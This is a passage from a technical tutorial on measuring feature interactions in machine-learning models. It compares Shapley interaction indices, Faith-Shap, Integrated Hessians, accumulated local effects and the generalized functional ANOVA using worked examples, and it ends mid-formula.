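At (1, 1, 1), each main effect is 1/4, and so is the pair component. x1 and x2 each get their main effect plus half of the pair component, or 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. In the house example from *Model Fingerprint*, location has an effect of $50,000 on its own and is part of two interactions worth $30,000 and $10,000. Its Shapley value includes half of each interaction, for a total of $50,000 + $15,000 + $5,000 = $70,000.

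We can't recover the components from these totals. The additive model 3x1/4 + 3x2/4 + x3/2 − 1/2 has the same average output as the running example, the same output at (1, 1, 1) and the same three Shapley values there. But switching x1 off lowers its output by 0.75, compared with 1 in the running example. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2023), Bordt and von Luxburg point out that a feature can get a score of zero while taking part in several interactions, if those interactions differ in sign.

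### Measuring a single pair

To see the interaction itself, we can generalise the four-query test to a mixed difference:

Δij v(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

The mixed difference of two features is the value with both features, minus the value with each alone, plus the value with neither. T is the context, the set of other features already known. With a baseline of zeros, the mixed difference for x1 and x2 is 1, whether or not x3 is on. If we average over unknown features instead, it is 1.25 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.25, which is the pair component at (1, 1, 1). For x1 and x3, the mixed difference is 0 with both methods.

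A mixed difference, like the four-query test, depends on the scale of the output, which matters in medical survival models. The standard Cox model adds up the features' effects on the logarithm of the hazard, the momentary risk of an event such as death. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (Langbein, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) proves that converting this model's output to the hazard itself or a survival probability introduces interactions.

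The H-statistic measures a pair over a whole dataset. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, compare the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their single curves:

H²jk = Σ [PDjk − PDj − PDk]² / Σ PDjk².

The sums run over the rows of the data, and all three functions average zero. For x1 and x2, the joint function consists of two main effects and the pair component, each with a variance of 1/16. The single curves explain everything except the pair component, so H² is (1/16) / (3/16) = 1/3. For x1 and x3, H² is 0.

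Because H² is a share of the pair's joint effect, it can be large for a pair that barely affects the output. If two features have no main effects and only a tiny interaction, their H² is 1. When we care only about influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing the interaction's variance by the variance of the whole model's output instead. In the running example, this gives (1/16) / (1/4) = 1/4.

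A fitted model will usually contain some interactions by chance, even if the true relationship has none. To find out how large H could be by chance, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, shuffle its errors among the rows and add them back to its predictions, which produces artificial data with no true interactions. They then refit the full model to these data and recalculate H, and repeat the procedure several times.

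In a simulation with 5,000 observations and 100 features, only eight features affected the outcome. Three of these formed a three-way interaction, two interacted as a pair and three acted separately. With ten artificial datasets for comparison, the statistics recovered this structure. The paper acknowledges that real data rarely have such a sharp division between strong interactions and none.

### Extending the Shapley value to pairs

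The H-statistic isn't designed to explain a single prediction. For that, several indices average the mixed difference over contexts. The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens developed in 1999, treats the pair as one fused player in a random order. The features that come before it form the context:

Iij = ΣT [|T|! (p − |T| − 2)! / (p − 1)!] × Δij v(T).

In the running example, the context is either empty or contains x3, and each case has a weight of 1/2. Both mixed differences are 0.25, so the index is 0.25. The index also equals the Shapley value of x1 when we always know x2 (0.5) minus its Shapley value when we never know x2 (0.25). Grabisch and Roubens made this relationship their recursive axiom.

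The index keeps each single feature's score at its Shapley value. These scores already add up to the whole difference of 1, so adding the pair's 0.25 brings the total to 1.25.

Dhamdhere and colleagues avoid this double counting with the Shapley–Taylor index. When explanations stop at pairs, a single feature gets only what it adds to the baseline alone, v({i}) − v(∅). A pair gets its average mixed difference over random orders of all the features, where the context consists of those that come before both members. For p features,

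Iij = (2/p) ΣT Δij v(T) / C(p − 1, |T|),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With three features, the empty context has a weight of 2/3 and the context with x3 has a weight of 1/3.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from a different property of the Shapley value. If we try to predict v(S) by adding up one score for each feature in S, the Shapley values are the best scores by weighted least squares, provided that the predictions for the empty set and the full set are exact. Faith-Shap adds scores for pairs to the same regression:

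minimise ΣS μ(S) × [v(S) − (scores of all features and pairs inside S)]²,

with weights μ(S) proportional to (p − 1) / [C(p, |S|) × |S| × (p − |S|)].

The results at (1, 1, 1), with unknown features averaged out, are:

| Measure | x1 | x2 | x3 | Pair x1, x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | – | 1 |
| Shapley interaction index, with Shapley values | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
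| Shapley–Taylor index | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

The last two rows reproduce the functional ANOVA exactly.

### Interactions from second derivatives

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients instead of the Shapley value. The integrated-gradients score of x1 changes with the input, so it is itself a function. We can therefore apply integrated gradients to it a second time and find out how much x2 contributed to the score of x1. For two different features and a baseline b, the result is

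Γij = (xi − bi)(xj − bj) ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ × ∂²f/∂xi∂xj (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

Integrated Hessians is named after the Hessian, the table of a function's second derivatives. When a feature is paired with itself (i = j), the formula has an additional term with the first derivative. The scores of all ordered pairs, including those of a feature with itself, sum to the output minus the baseline output.

In a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so the formula would give zero for every interaction. Janizek and colleagues avoid this without retraining the network by replacing each ReLU with SoftPlus, (1/k) log(1 + e^(kz)), a smooth curve that approaches the ReLU as k grows.

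For the running example with a baseline of (0, 0, 0), as k grows, the curvature concentrates at the midpoint of the path, where x1 + x2 crosses 1. The integral approaches (ln 2)/4, or about 0.17, for each ordering of x1 and x2, which gives the pair about 0.35 in total. Each of x1 and x2 also gets about 0.33 from being paired with itself, and x3 gets 0.5.

With the same baseline, the mixed difference is 1, much more than 0.35. Part of the gap comes from what the model does between the eight inputs. If we replace the threshold unit with the product x1x2, all eight outputs stay the same, but the pair gets 0.25 in each order, or 0.5 in total. The Shapley-based indices don't change, because here they use only combinations of the input's and the baseline's values.

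The rest of the gap comes from applying the method twice. Integrated gradients splits x1x2 equally between the two features, and the second application splits each half again. Half of the interaction therefore ends up in the scores for x1 paired with x1 and x2 paired with x2. Janizek and colleagues interpret these self-pairings as main effects, but when the baseline is zero, neither feature in x1x2 has an effect on its own.

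The method still shows interactions that single-feature scores miss. For example, a model might compute x1 + x2 − 2x1x2, which is 1 when exactly one input is on. Integrated gradients gives both features a score of 0 at (1, 1), the same as at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Hessians also gives only zeros at (0, 0), but at (1, 1) it gives each feature 0.5 for its pairing with itself and −0.5 for the interaction in each order.

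Janizek and colleagues also compared two sentiment classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pretrained transformer classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A smaller convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad". The interactions help explain why only the transformer classified the sentence correctly.

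*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) generalises integrated gradients to interactions of any order. For each feature, it defines an operation that turns a model into that feature's integrated-gradients score. Applying two such operations in succession gives Integrated Hessians, and applying three gives scores for triples of features. The order of the operations doesn't matter, and summing the scores over one feature index gives the scores one order below. If the model is additive, all scores that involve two different features are zero.

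Triples are necessary because pairs can be ambiguous. Butler and colleagues trained a Gaussian process, a flexible regression model, on 500 noisy samples of

3x1x2x3 + x4 + x5 + x5x6 + x6x7x8.

The second-order scores link each pair among x1, x2 and x3, but three separate products of pairs would produce the same links. The third-order scores recovered the triples. However, much of a pure three-way interaction's score goes to triples that repeat a feature. For x1x2x3, each of the 27 ordered triples gets 1/27 of the output, and only six contain three different features.

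### Where do the indices put a three-way interaction?

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) characterises these methods by how they distribute synergies, its term for the separate interaction effects in a model. An explanation that stops at pairs has no entry for a three-way interaction, so each method needs a rule for handling it.

The function x1x2x3, evaluated at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, outputs 1 only if all three inputs are on. The mixed difference for x1 and x2 is 0 when x3 is off and 1 when x3 is on. The Shapley interaction index averages these to 1/2. The Shapley–Taylor index gives the case where x3 is on a weight of 1/3, so each pair gets 1/3, and the single features get 0.

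For Faith-Shap, symmetry gives every feature the same score a and every pair the same score b. Completeness requires 3a + 3b = 1. The true output is 0 with one or two features on, so the errors are a with one feature and 2a + b = a + 1/3 with two. The regression weights both cases equally, so the squared error is smallest when a = −1/6 and b = 1/2.

| Measure | Each feature | Each pair | Sum | Predicted output with two features on |
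|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index, with Shapley values | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/2 | 7/6 |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Integrated Hessians, both orders combined | 1/9 | 2/9 | 1 | 4/9 |

The last column is the sum of the scores of two features and their pair. The correct value is 0, and Faith-Shap comes closest. For a product of four features, each method gives a pair a different score: 1/3 for the Shapley interaction index, 3/10 for Faith-Shap, 1/6 for Shapley–Taylor and 1/8 for Integrated Hessians.

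Tsai and colleagues trace the disagreement among the Shapley-based indices to their axioms. Linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency determine the Shapley value uniquely, but many indices satisfy the corresponding axioms for pairs. Each index therefore adds another requirement and has to give something up:

- **The Shapley interaction index** keeps the recursive axiom and gives up efficiency. For a product of n features, its pair scores alone add up to n/2, although the output is only 1.
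- **The Shapley–Taylor index** keeps efficiency and gives up the recursive axiom. It adds the interaction distribution axiom, which bars a pure interaction from contributing to the scores of smaller sets unless they have the largest size in the explanation. This costs it the best fit to the model.
- **Faith-Shap** keeps efficiency and requires the best fit. It gives up both the recursive and the interaction distribution axioms, so a pure triple can change the scores of single features.

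Integrated Hessians also satisfies completeness, but it credits part of a pure interaction to single features.

Tsai and colleagues illustrate a drawback of the Shapley–Taylor rule with a team of 11 people. A person working alone produces nothing. In larger teams, everyone contributes 1, but each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation, so the whole team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because nobody produces anything alone, and divides the 5.5 among the 55 pairs. Each pair therefore gets +0.1, as if people worked better together. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the example. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair exactly 0.

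But Faith-Shap's scores can be misleading too. In the model x1 + x2 + x3 + 12x1x2x3, each feature adds 1 on its own, and switching one on never lowers the output. Faith-Shap still gives each feature 1 − 12/6 = −1, while Shapley–Taylor gives it 1. A negative score makes sense as a regression coefficient, but a reader would probably take it to mean the feature lowers the output.

A majority vote among three inputs, which outputs 1 if at least two are on, shows how much the interpretations can differ. The mixed difference for x1 and x2 is +1 when x3 is off and −1 when x3 is on. At (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the Shapley interaction index averages these two values to 0, and by symmetry every other pair also gets 0. Faith-Shap also gives each pair 0, and it gives each feature 1/3, whereas Shapley–Taylor gives each pair 1/3 and each feature 0.

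Dhamdhere and colleagues consider Shapley–Taylor's scores more intuitive, because a majority needs more than one vote. Faith-Shap's scores are better for predicting the output for other combinations of inputs. The true output is 0 with one input on and 1 with two. Faith-Shap's scores give 1/3 and 2/3, while Shapley–Taylor's give 0 and 1/3.

### Growing orders and additive models

The Shapley-based indices agree if the explanation can include interactions among as many features as the model's own interactions involve. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this using generalised additive models (GAMs), which are sums of functions that each depend on only a few features. A GAM of order 1 has a separate curve for each feature, and a GAM of order 2 also has functions of pairs. If a model is a GAM of order n and the features are independent, then its Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores of order n equal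 its functional ANOVA components. So do its n-Shapley values, a family of explanations that Bordt and von Luxburg introduce.

The family starts with the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1. At n = 2, we add the Shapley interaction index for pairs and take half of each pair's score back from its two members:

φi(2) = φi − ½ Σj Iij.

In the running example, this reduces x1's score from 3/8 to its main effect, 3/8 − 1/8 = 1/4. Going to order 3 changes nothing because the example has no three-way interaction. When n equals the number of features, the scores form a complete decomposition of the model, which Bordt and von Luxburg call the Shapley-GAM. With independent features and averaging, this decomposition is the functional ANOVA. Every other value function has its own decomposition, so the choice of value function also determines what counts as a main effect.

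The link to GAMs explains why dots often scatter vertically in plots of a feature's Shapley value against the feature's own value, where each dot is one row of data. If the model is a GAM of order 1, the dots lie exactly on the feature's curve. Otherwise they scatter because each dot includes shares of interactions. In the running example, x1 = 1 has a Shapley value of 3/8 when x2 is on and 1/8 when x2 is off.

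We can also find out how complex a model's interactions are by increasing n until the scores stop changing. Bordt and von Luxburg did this for several types of model on four small datasets. A random forest that predicts income from census data relied on interactions of very high order. Nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar known cases, also had very high-order interactions, but tended to be less accurate than GAMs with no interactions. Complex interactions therefore do not always mean that a model has learned something useful. They also do not always make a model hard to explain, since we can explain a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction by showing the similar cases it used.

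### Finding groups before scoring them

The Archipelago method of Tsang and colleagues finds interactions and scores them in separate steps. To find groups of interacting features, it calculates the mixed difference for each pair of features from the four combinations of their actual and baseline values. It then scores each group, as the first section described, by how much the model's output changes when the group's features move from their baseline to their actual values while the other features stay at baseline.

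In principle, the test should cover every combination of the remaining features, but Archipelago uses only two contexts, one with all the other features at their actual values and one with all of them at the baseline. It squares the two mixed differences and averages the squares. In the majority vote, the differences are +1 and −1. Their squares don't cancel, so Archipelago finds the interactions that the Shapley interaction index averages to zero. It then merges overlapping pairs into larger groups. In the running example, this produces the groups {x1, x2} and {x3}.

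A method that uses two contexts can miss interactions that need a mixture of actual and baseline values. For example, with an input of (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros, it would miss a term that is non-zero only when x1, x2 and x3 are on and x4, x5 and x6 are off. Tsang and colleagues assume that such cases are unlikely because a baseline value, such as a blank in place of a word, carries no meaning. This assumption is reasonable for text, but less so for a medical record, where "no fever" can be as informative as "fever".

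Tsang and colleagues tested Archipelago on four artificial functions of 40 features. One was a sum of products, and most methods, including Archipelago, ranked all its interacting pairs above the others. The other three functions contained logical ANDs of up to 20 features. Archipelago again ranked the pairs perfectly, while four competing methods scored between 0.48 and 0.56 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Two features in a 20-feature AND interact only when the other 18 are all on, which happens in about one in 262,000 random contexts. But Tsang and colleagues designed these functions around the contexts that Archipelago checks, so the comparison favours it.

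Their sentiment example shows why finding and scoring interactions are different tasks. In a negative review containing the words "bad" and "awful", Archipelago gives the pair a negative score, while the Shapley–Taylor index gives it a positive one. Suppose, for example, that the sentiment score is 0 with neither word, −2 with either word alone and −3 with both. Together, the words lower the score by 3, so Archipelago gives the pair −3. The mixed difference is −3 + 2 + 2 + 0 = +1, which is positive because the second word lowers the score by less than it would alone.

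Both signs are correct, but they measure different things. Tsai and colleagues found the same pattern when they used Faith-Shap to explain a language model's predictions on film reviews. "Appalling" and "waste" had an interaction of +0.357 in a review the model classified as negative. In another review, "never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818, since never forgetting a film is praise. A positive interaction between two negative words can therefore mean either redundancy or a reversal, and we need the words' own scores to tell which.

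Tsang and colleagues argue that people find Archipelago's scores easier to interpret. They compared each method's most extreme phrase scores with human ratings of the phrases' sentiment. The correlation was 0.84 for Archipelago, 0.74 for integrated gradients, 0.29 for Shapley–Taylor and −0.02 for the Shapley interaction index. This is good evidence for using Archipelago to describe what a phrase contributes. But the raters judged the sentiment of whole phrases, not how much the words changed each other's effects, so the test provides little evidence about how well the two Shapley indices measure interactions.

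### What form does the interaction take?

A single score also can't show how an interaction changes over a feature's range. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, estimate its form from local effects, the slopes of the model's output with respect to one feature at different data points. For example, the slope of x1³ + x2 + 0.5x1x2 with respect to x1 is 3x1² + 0.5x2. If we fix x1, the slope can vary only because of the interaction with x2. The method uses this as follows:

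1. Choose a feature and divide its range into intervals.
2. For each row in an interval, move the feature from the lower edge to the upper edge while keeping the other features fixed. Divide the change in output by the width of the interval.
3. In each interval, fit a GAM that predicts these slopes from the other features. Its curve for x2 shows how x2 changes the effect of the chosen feature there.
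4. Test whether each curve is flat, and combine the results across intervals to decide which features interact.
5. Compare the curves of different intervals to classify the interaction.

Suppose x1 is the chosen feature. If the curves are the same in every interval, the interaction is linear in x1, as in x1x2². If the curves have the same shape but different heights, the interaction is a function of x1 multiplied by a function of x2, such as x1² exp(x2). If the shape changes between intervals, as for sin(πx1x2), the method plots one curve of the interaction for each interval.

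This can distinguish functions that agree on all eight inputs of the running example. Suppose x1 and x2 can take any value between 0 and 1. The slope of x1x2 with respect to x1 is x2, so plotting it against x2 gives the same rising line in every interval of x1. The slope of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) with respect to x1 jumps from 0 to 1 when x2 passes 1 − x1, so the location of the jump changes from one interval of x1 to the next.

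Heiß and colleagues tested SAILS on known functions of nine features, with 1,000 samples and 30 repetitions. When the features were independent and interacted only in pairs, it classified every interaction correctly and rarely reported one that didn't exist. With correlated features and higher-order interactions, it could still detect interactions reliably but not classify them reliably. After they added the term x1x2x3, it no longer classified any of the nonlinear products correctly, including those that involved neither x2 nor x3. The method's theory also rests on an unproven conjecture that the fitted curves approximate the derivatives of the functional ANOVA components.

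Another application of SAILS used a boosted tree model that predicts hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, and explained 92% of the variance on test data. All six other features in the analysis interacted with the chosen feature, solar radiation. The model predicted extra consumption when low radiation coincided with low temperatures, which fits a need for light and heat, and when high radiation coincided with high temperatures, which fits a need for cooling. None of the interactions met the threshold for a simple form, which required one curve to explain 90% of the variation. Wind speed came closest, with a product of two separate functions explaining 88.9%.

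## What changes when features are correlated?

To calculate the functional ANOVA and the Shapley values in the last two sections, we averaged the model's output over the features we didn't know. When features are correlated, we can do this in at least two sensible ways.

Marginal averaging draws the unknown features from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values, so the value function is v(S) = E[f(xS, X−S)], where X−S stands for the features outside S. Partial dependence curves use this kind of averaging. Conditional averaging draws the unknown features only from values that fit the known ones, so the value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | XS = xS].

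Suppose x1 and x2 in the running example are each on half the time but agree in 75% of rows. Under marginal averaging, switching x1 on still raises the average output by 0.5, because x2 is on in half of all rows. Under conditional averaging, x2 is on in 75% of the rows with x1 on and 25% of the rows with x1 off, so the average output rises by 0.75, from 0.25 to 1. The extra 0.25 comes from x2, which tends to be on when x1 is.

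The difference is largest when one feature copies another. Let x1, x2 and x3 be independent again, and bring back the fourth input x4, which always equals x1 and which the model ignores. When all four inputs are on, the Shapley values are:

| Averaging | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.25 | 0.167 | 1 |

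Conditional averaging gives x1 and x4 the same score because we can work out either one from the other. It also ranks x1 below x3, although adding x4 didn't change what the model does.

### Describing the model or the data

The main argument for marginal averaging is that it credits features for what the model does with them. An input the model ignores gets zero, and in an additive model each feature's curve is its own term. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, show how far conditional measures can depart from this. Suppose the model is x1 + x2 + x3/2, where all three features are standard normal, x1 and x2 have correlation r, and x3 is independent of both. The total Sobol index, before it is divided by the output variance, is 1 − r² for x1 and 0.25 for x3. At r = 0.9, x1 scores only 0.19 and seems less important than x3, although x1's coefficient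 is twice as large.

Marginal averaging evaluates the model on inputs that hardly ever occur. At r = 0.9, x1 and x2 differ by more than 1.34 in about 0.3% of real rows, but in 34% of the combinations created by drawing them independently. Training puts almost no constraint on the model's output for those inputs.

When features are correlated, partial dependence curves can be misleading even if the model predicts well. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows this with 200 points scattered closely around the line x1 = x2, where the true function is x1 + x2². A regression tree with 100 leaves fitted the points well, but its partial dependence curve was much too high for small x1 because the average included combinations of a small x1 and a large x2, where the tree had no data. Apley then fitted neural networks to 50 new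 datasets with some added noise. The networks predicted almost as well as the noise allowed, yet many of their partial dependence curves were useless as a guide to the true effects.

These curves still describe the networks correctly, because the networks do produce those outputs. But the curves are misleading about the outcome and about how the networks behave on inputs they will actually receive.

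Conditional averaging uses only realistic inputs, so two models that give the same outputs on those inputs get the same scores. For example, ReLU(x4 + x2 − 1) + x3/2 gives the same output as the running example whenever x4 = x1. For this second model, marginal averaging moves all of x1's credit to x4, while conditional averaging leaves the scores in the table unchanged. Conditional averaging suits a scientist who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease.

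Marginal and conditional averaging can both be useful in an audit. Suppose a lender's model uses an applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity. Marginal averaging gives ethnicity a score of zero, while conditional averaging gives it some credit if it helps to predict the postcode. That credit is evidence that the model treats ethnic groups differently, but not that it uses ethnicity as an input.

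Researchers disagree about whether querying unrealistic inputs is worse than underestimating an important feature. Zhu and Apley report that Hooker, Mentch and Zhou recommended conditional permutation measures in 2021, but Zhu and Apley consider the two problems equally serious. Conditional distributions are also hard to estimate, because few rows match the known values of many features at once.

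### A sum and a product

Two simple functions show what each kind of averaging does. Let x1 and x2 be jointly standard normal with correlation r, so the average of x2 given x1 is rx1.

For f = x1 + x2, marginal averaging gives x1 a slope of 1 and finds no interaction. Conditional averaging gives

E[f | x1] = x1 + rx1 = (1 + r)x1,

and the same for x2. If we subtract both main effects from f, what remains is

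x1 + x2 − (1 + r)x1 − (1 + r)x2 = −r(x1 + x2).

Under the formula for independent features, this remainder would count as an interaction, although the model is a plain sum. At x1 = x2 = 1 with r = 0.9, the main effects are 1.9 each and the remainder is −1.8. Regressing f on x1 alone would also give the slope 1 + r. Statisticians call the excess r omitted-variable bias.

For f = x1x2, the partial dependence on x1 is zero because x2 has mean zero. The conditional average of f given x1 is rx1², or r(x1² − 1) after centring. When the correlation r is positive, this curve is U-shaped because x2 usually has the same sign as x1 when x1 is far from zero, so their product is usually positive.

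### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley introduced in the same paper, use realistic inputs without crediting x1 for the separate effect of x2. The method measures small changes and adds them up:

1. As in SAILS, divide the range of feature j into intervals, and record how each row's output changes when only feature j moves from the lower edge of its interval to the upper edge.
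2. Average these changes within each interval.
3. Starting from the lowest interval, add up the averages to get a curve.
4. Subtract the curve's average over the data.

In the limit of narrow intervals, the curve before centring is

ALEj(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xj | xj = z] dz,

where the integral runs from the bottom of the feature's range to x. Each row moves only within its own interval, so the altered inputs stay close to real ones.

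For f = x1 + x2, x2 cancels when we take the difference between the two edges, so ALE recovers the slope of 1. For f = x1x2, the local slope is x2, which averages rz among rows with x1 = z. Adding up these slopes gives rx1²/2, or (r/2)(x1² − 1) after centring. (Apley prints r(x1² − 1), but the paper's own definition gives half of that.) ALE measures only the effect of changing x1 while x2 stays fixed, which gives a slope of rx1. The conditional curve has a slope of 2rx1 because it also includes the equal effect of x2 changing along with x1.

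In Apley's simulations, the ALE curves were close to the true effects in all 50 datasets. But an ALE curve doesn't show how any particular row's output would change over the whole range of a feature, because it joins changes from different rows. For the product x1·x2, each row's output is a straight line in x1 with slope x2, so no row follows the U-shaped ALE curve.

### Turning local effects into an importance score

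The variance of an ALE curve can measure the importance of a main effect, but it misses interactions that cancel in the average. For x1x2 with independent features, the curve is flat, so its variance is zero. Zhu and Apley therefore keep the individual changes in prediction separate. Their method, path ALE, joins one change from each interval into a curve and repeats this until it has used every change. It then shifts the curves so they all cross zero at the same value of the feature, usually close to its average. The feature's importance is the variance over all the curves and all the feature's values in the data.

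If a feature doesn't interact with others, the changes within an interval are identical, all the curves coincide, and the score equals the variance of the ALE curve. Zhu and Apley prove that the score is larger whenever the feature does interact. For example, in

x1 + x2 + 2(x1 − 0.5)(x2 − 0.5)

with independent features spread evenly between 0 and 1, the local slope of x1 is 2x2. Sorting the changes by x2 gives straight lines with slopes from 0 to 2. The variance of the ALE curve is 1/12, while the variance over all the lines is 1/9. These are also the variances that the functional ANOVA gives for the main effect of x1 and for its total effect.

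The scores depend on which changes we join into a curve. The simplest rule joins the smallest change from every interval into one curve, the second smallest into another, and so on. If the model's output is noisy, this rule exaggerates the feature's importance because the lowest random values all end up in one curve and the highest in another. Zhu and Apley also offer a rule that joins changes from rows with similar values of the other features. It repeatedly splits the rows of every interval in half, using the feature that best separates large changes from small ones, until each branch contains one row per interval.

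The scores were tested on neural networks trained on data like Apley's, with 200 observations and 100 repetitions. The table shows the square roots of the scores, which should be about 0.29 for x1 and 0.30 for x2 according to the function that generated the data.

| Measure | x1, average | x2, average | Average gap | x1 and x2 in the most extreme repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE, main effect | 0.288 | 0.307 | 0.051 | 0.202 and 0.379 |
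| Path ALE, joining similar rows | 0.289 | 0.308 | 0.050 | 0.202 and 0.379 |
| Marginal Shapley values | 0.301 | 0.328 | 0.127 | 0.689 and 0.005 |

All the measures were about right on average, but the Shapley values varied much more than the others. The comparison uses the true function as its standard, not the fitted networks. In the most extreme repetition, the Shapley values may have correctly described a network that depended almost entirely on x1 for unrealistic inputs. The results support using ALE to describe how a model behaves near its data.

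### Hierarchical orthogonality

Conditional averaging finds an interaction in x1 + x2 because it estimates each main effect separately, without adjusting for the other feature. The generalized functional ANOVA determines all the components together, much as multiple regression does with its coefficients.

When features are independent, all the components are orthogonal to one another. Correlation generally makes this impossible, so the generalized decomposition requires only hierarchical orthogonality, which means that each component must be orthogonal to every function of a smaller set of its own features. For a pair of features, f12 must average to zero over the conditional distribution of x2 given any fixed x1, and likewise with x1 and x2 swapped. Ferrere and colleagues trace this condition to Stone's work in 1994 and credit Hooker with turning it into an optimisation problem for dependent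 features in 2007.

The sum x1 + x2 then has the main effects x1 and x2 and no interaction. For the product, we can guess that the main effects have the form a(x1² − 1) and a(x2² − 1), and find a from the condition. The remainder is

f12 = x1x2 − r − a(x1² − 1) − a(x2² − 1).

For a given x1, the average of x2² − 1 is r²(x1² − 1). The average of f12 is therefore

(r − a − ar²)(x1² − 1),

which is zero for every x1 only if a = r/(1 + r²). König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, derive the same coefficient as part of a longer example.

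The four methods thus give four different main effects for the same product. The last column shows how much of the variance of x1x2 remains when we subtract the main effects of both features:

| Method | Main effect of x1 | Coefficient at r = 0.9 | Variance left at r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Conditional averaging | r(x1² − 1) | 0.90 | 66% |
| Accumulated local effects | (r/2)(x1² − 1) | 0.45 | 2.0% |
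| Generalized functional ANOVA | r/(1 + r²) · (x1² − 1) | 0.497 | 1.1% |

With two features, the generalized functional ANOVA always leaves the least variance unexplained, because its main effects form the best additive approximation. (With three or more, this can fail, since the component for x1 and x2 may be correlated with x3.) At r = 0.9, x1 and x2 are nearly equal, so their product is close to (x1² + x2²)/2, which is additive. Conditional averaging does badly because it counts the shared part twice. Apley doubts that main effects mean much when correlated features interact strongly, and recommends always looking at the pair as well. The table supports this advice, since the main effects are zero under one valid definition and explain almost everything under another.

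In the running example with 75% agreement, the generalized main effects of x1 and x2 are still ±0.25, and the pair component is 0.125 when the two inputs agree and −0.375 when they differ. If we instead apply the formula for independent features to conditional averages, the pair component is −0.125 when both inputs are on. This would suggest that the two inputs weaken each other, although the unit needs both.

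Under hierarchical orthogonality, the components of separate features can be correlated. Their variances then don't add up to the variance of the output, so Sobol indices are no longer simple shares of it. For example, if x1 and x2 each have variance 1 and their correlation is r, the main effects of x1 + x2 have a variance of 1 each, but the output has a variance of 2 + 2r.

### An explicit basis for the components

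The condition says what the components must satisfy but not how to find them. In May 2026, Ferrere and colleagues gave an explicit set of building blocks for continuous features with values between −1 and 1. For a set S, each block has the form

[product of φ(xj) over the features j in S] / pS(xS),

up to a constant. Each φ is a Legendre polynomial of degree 1 or higher, a standard type of polynomial that integrates to zero between −1 and 1. The denominator pS is the joint density of the features in S.

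Dividing by the density makes the blocks hierarchically orthogonal. If we multiply a block for x1 and x2 by any function g(x1) and take the average, each point is weighted by the density p12, which cancels the denominator. This leaves an integral over x1 times the integral of φ(x2). The second integral is zero, so the average is zero.

Ferrere and colleagues prove that the blocks form a Riesz basis, so every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in the blocks, and a small change in the function causes only a small change in the coefficients. The component of a set S is the part of the expansion that uses the blocks for S, so we can find the components by estimating the coefficients, for instance by least squares.

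The proof requires the joint density to stay between two positive constants everywhere in the box, so no combination of values there can be impossible or arbitrarily rare. Normally distributed features don't meet this requirement because their range is unlimited and their density approaches zero, so we had to check the condition directly for the product. Many real datasets don't meet it either, because some combinations are impossible. For example, a flat's bedrooms can't have a larger area than the whole flat. The densities also have to be estimated in practice, and Ferrere and colleagues leave the accuracy of the resulting estimates to later work.

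Ferrere and colleagues' March 2026 paper on categorical features uses probabilities instead of densities. For two binary inputs, the pair's block is 1/p(x1, x2) when the inputs agree and −1/p(x1, x2) when they differ. With 75% agreement, these values are 8/3 and −8, which have the same ratio as 0.125 and −0.375. They show that such an expansion exists for any dependence between the features, even if some combinations never occur. But it is unique only if all combinations can occur. If x4 always equals x1, we can move any part of x1's main effect to x4 without changing any output on real data. In such cases, they prefer the expansion with the fewest high-order interactions.

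### Separating a feature's own contribution

The methods described so far explain a model's output, whereas König and colleagues ask how well the features predict the actual outcome Y, and why. Their DIP decomposition ("disentangling interactions and dependencies") starts from the predictive power of a set of features, v(S) = Var(E[Y | XS]). This is the part of the variance of Y that the best possible model could explain with those features.

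A common importance score, LOCO (leave one covariate out), measures how much predictive power we lose when we remove a feature and retrain the model. The score can be low because the feature is uninformative or because other features carry the same information. DIP separates these cases in three steps:

1. Find the best prediction of the form g1 + g2, where g1 uses only the feature in question and g2 uses all the others, with any interactions among them.
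2. Call the difference between this and the best unrestricted prediction h. The variance of h is the contribution of interactions between the feature and the rest.
3. Calculate the contribution of dependencies, Dep, from g1 and g2.

The LOCO score is then

LOCO = v(feature alone) + Var(h) − Dep,

where

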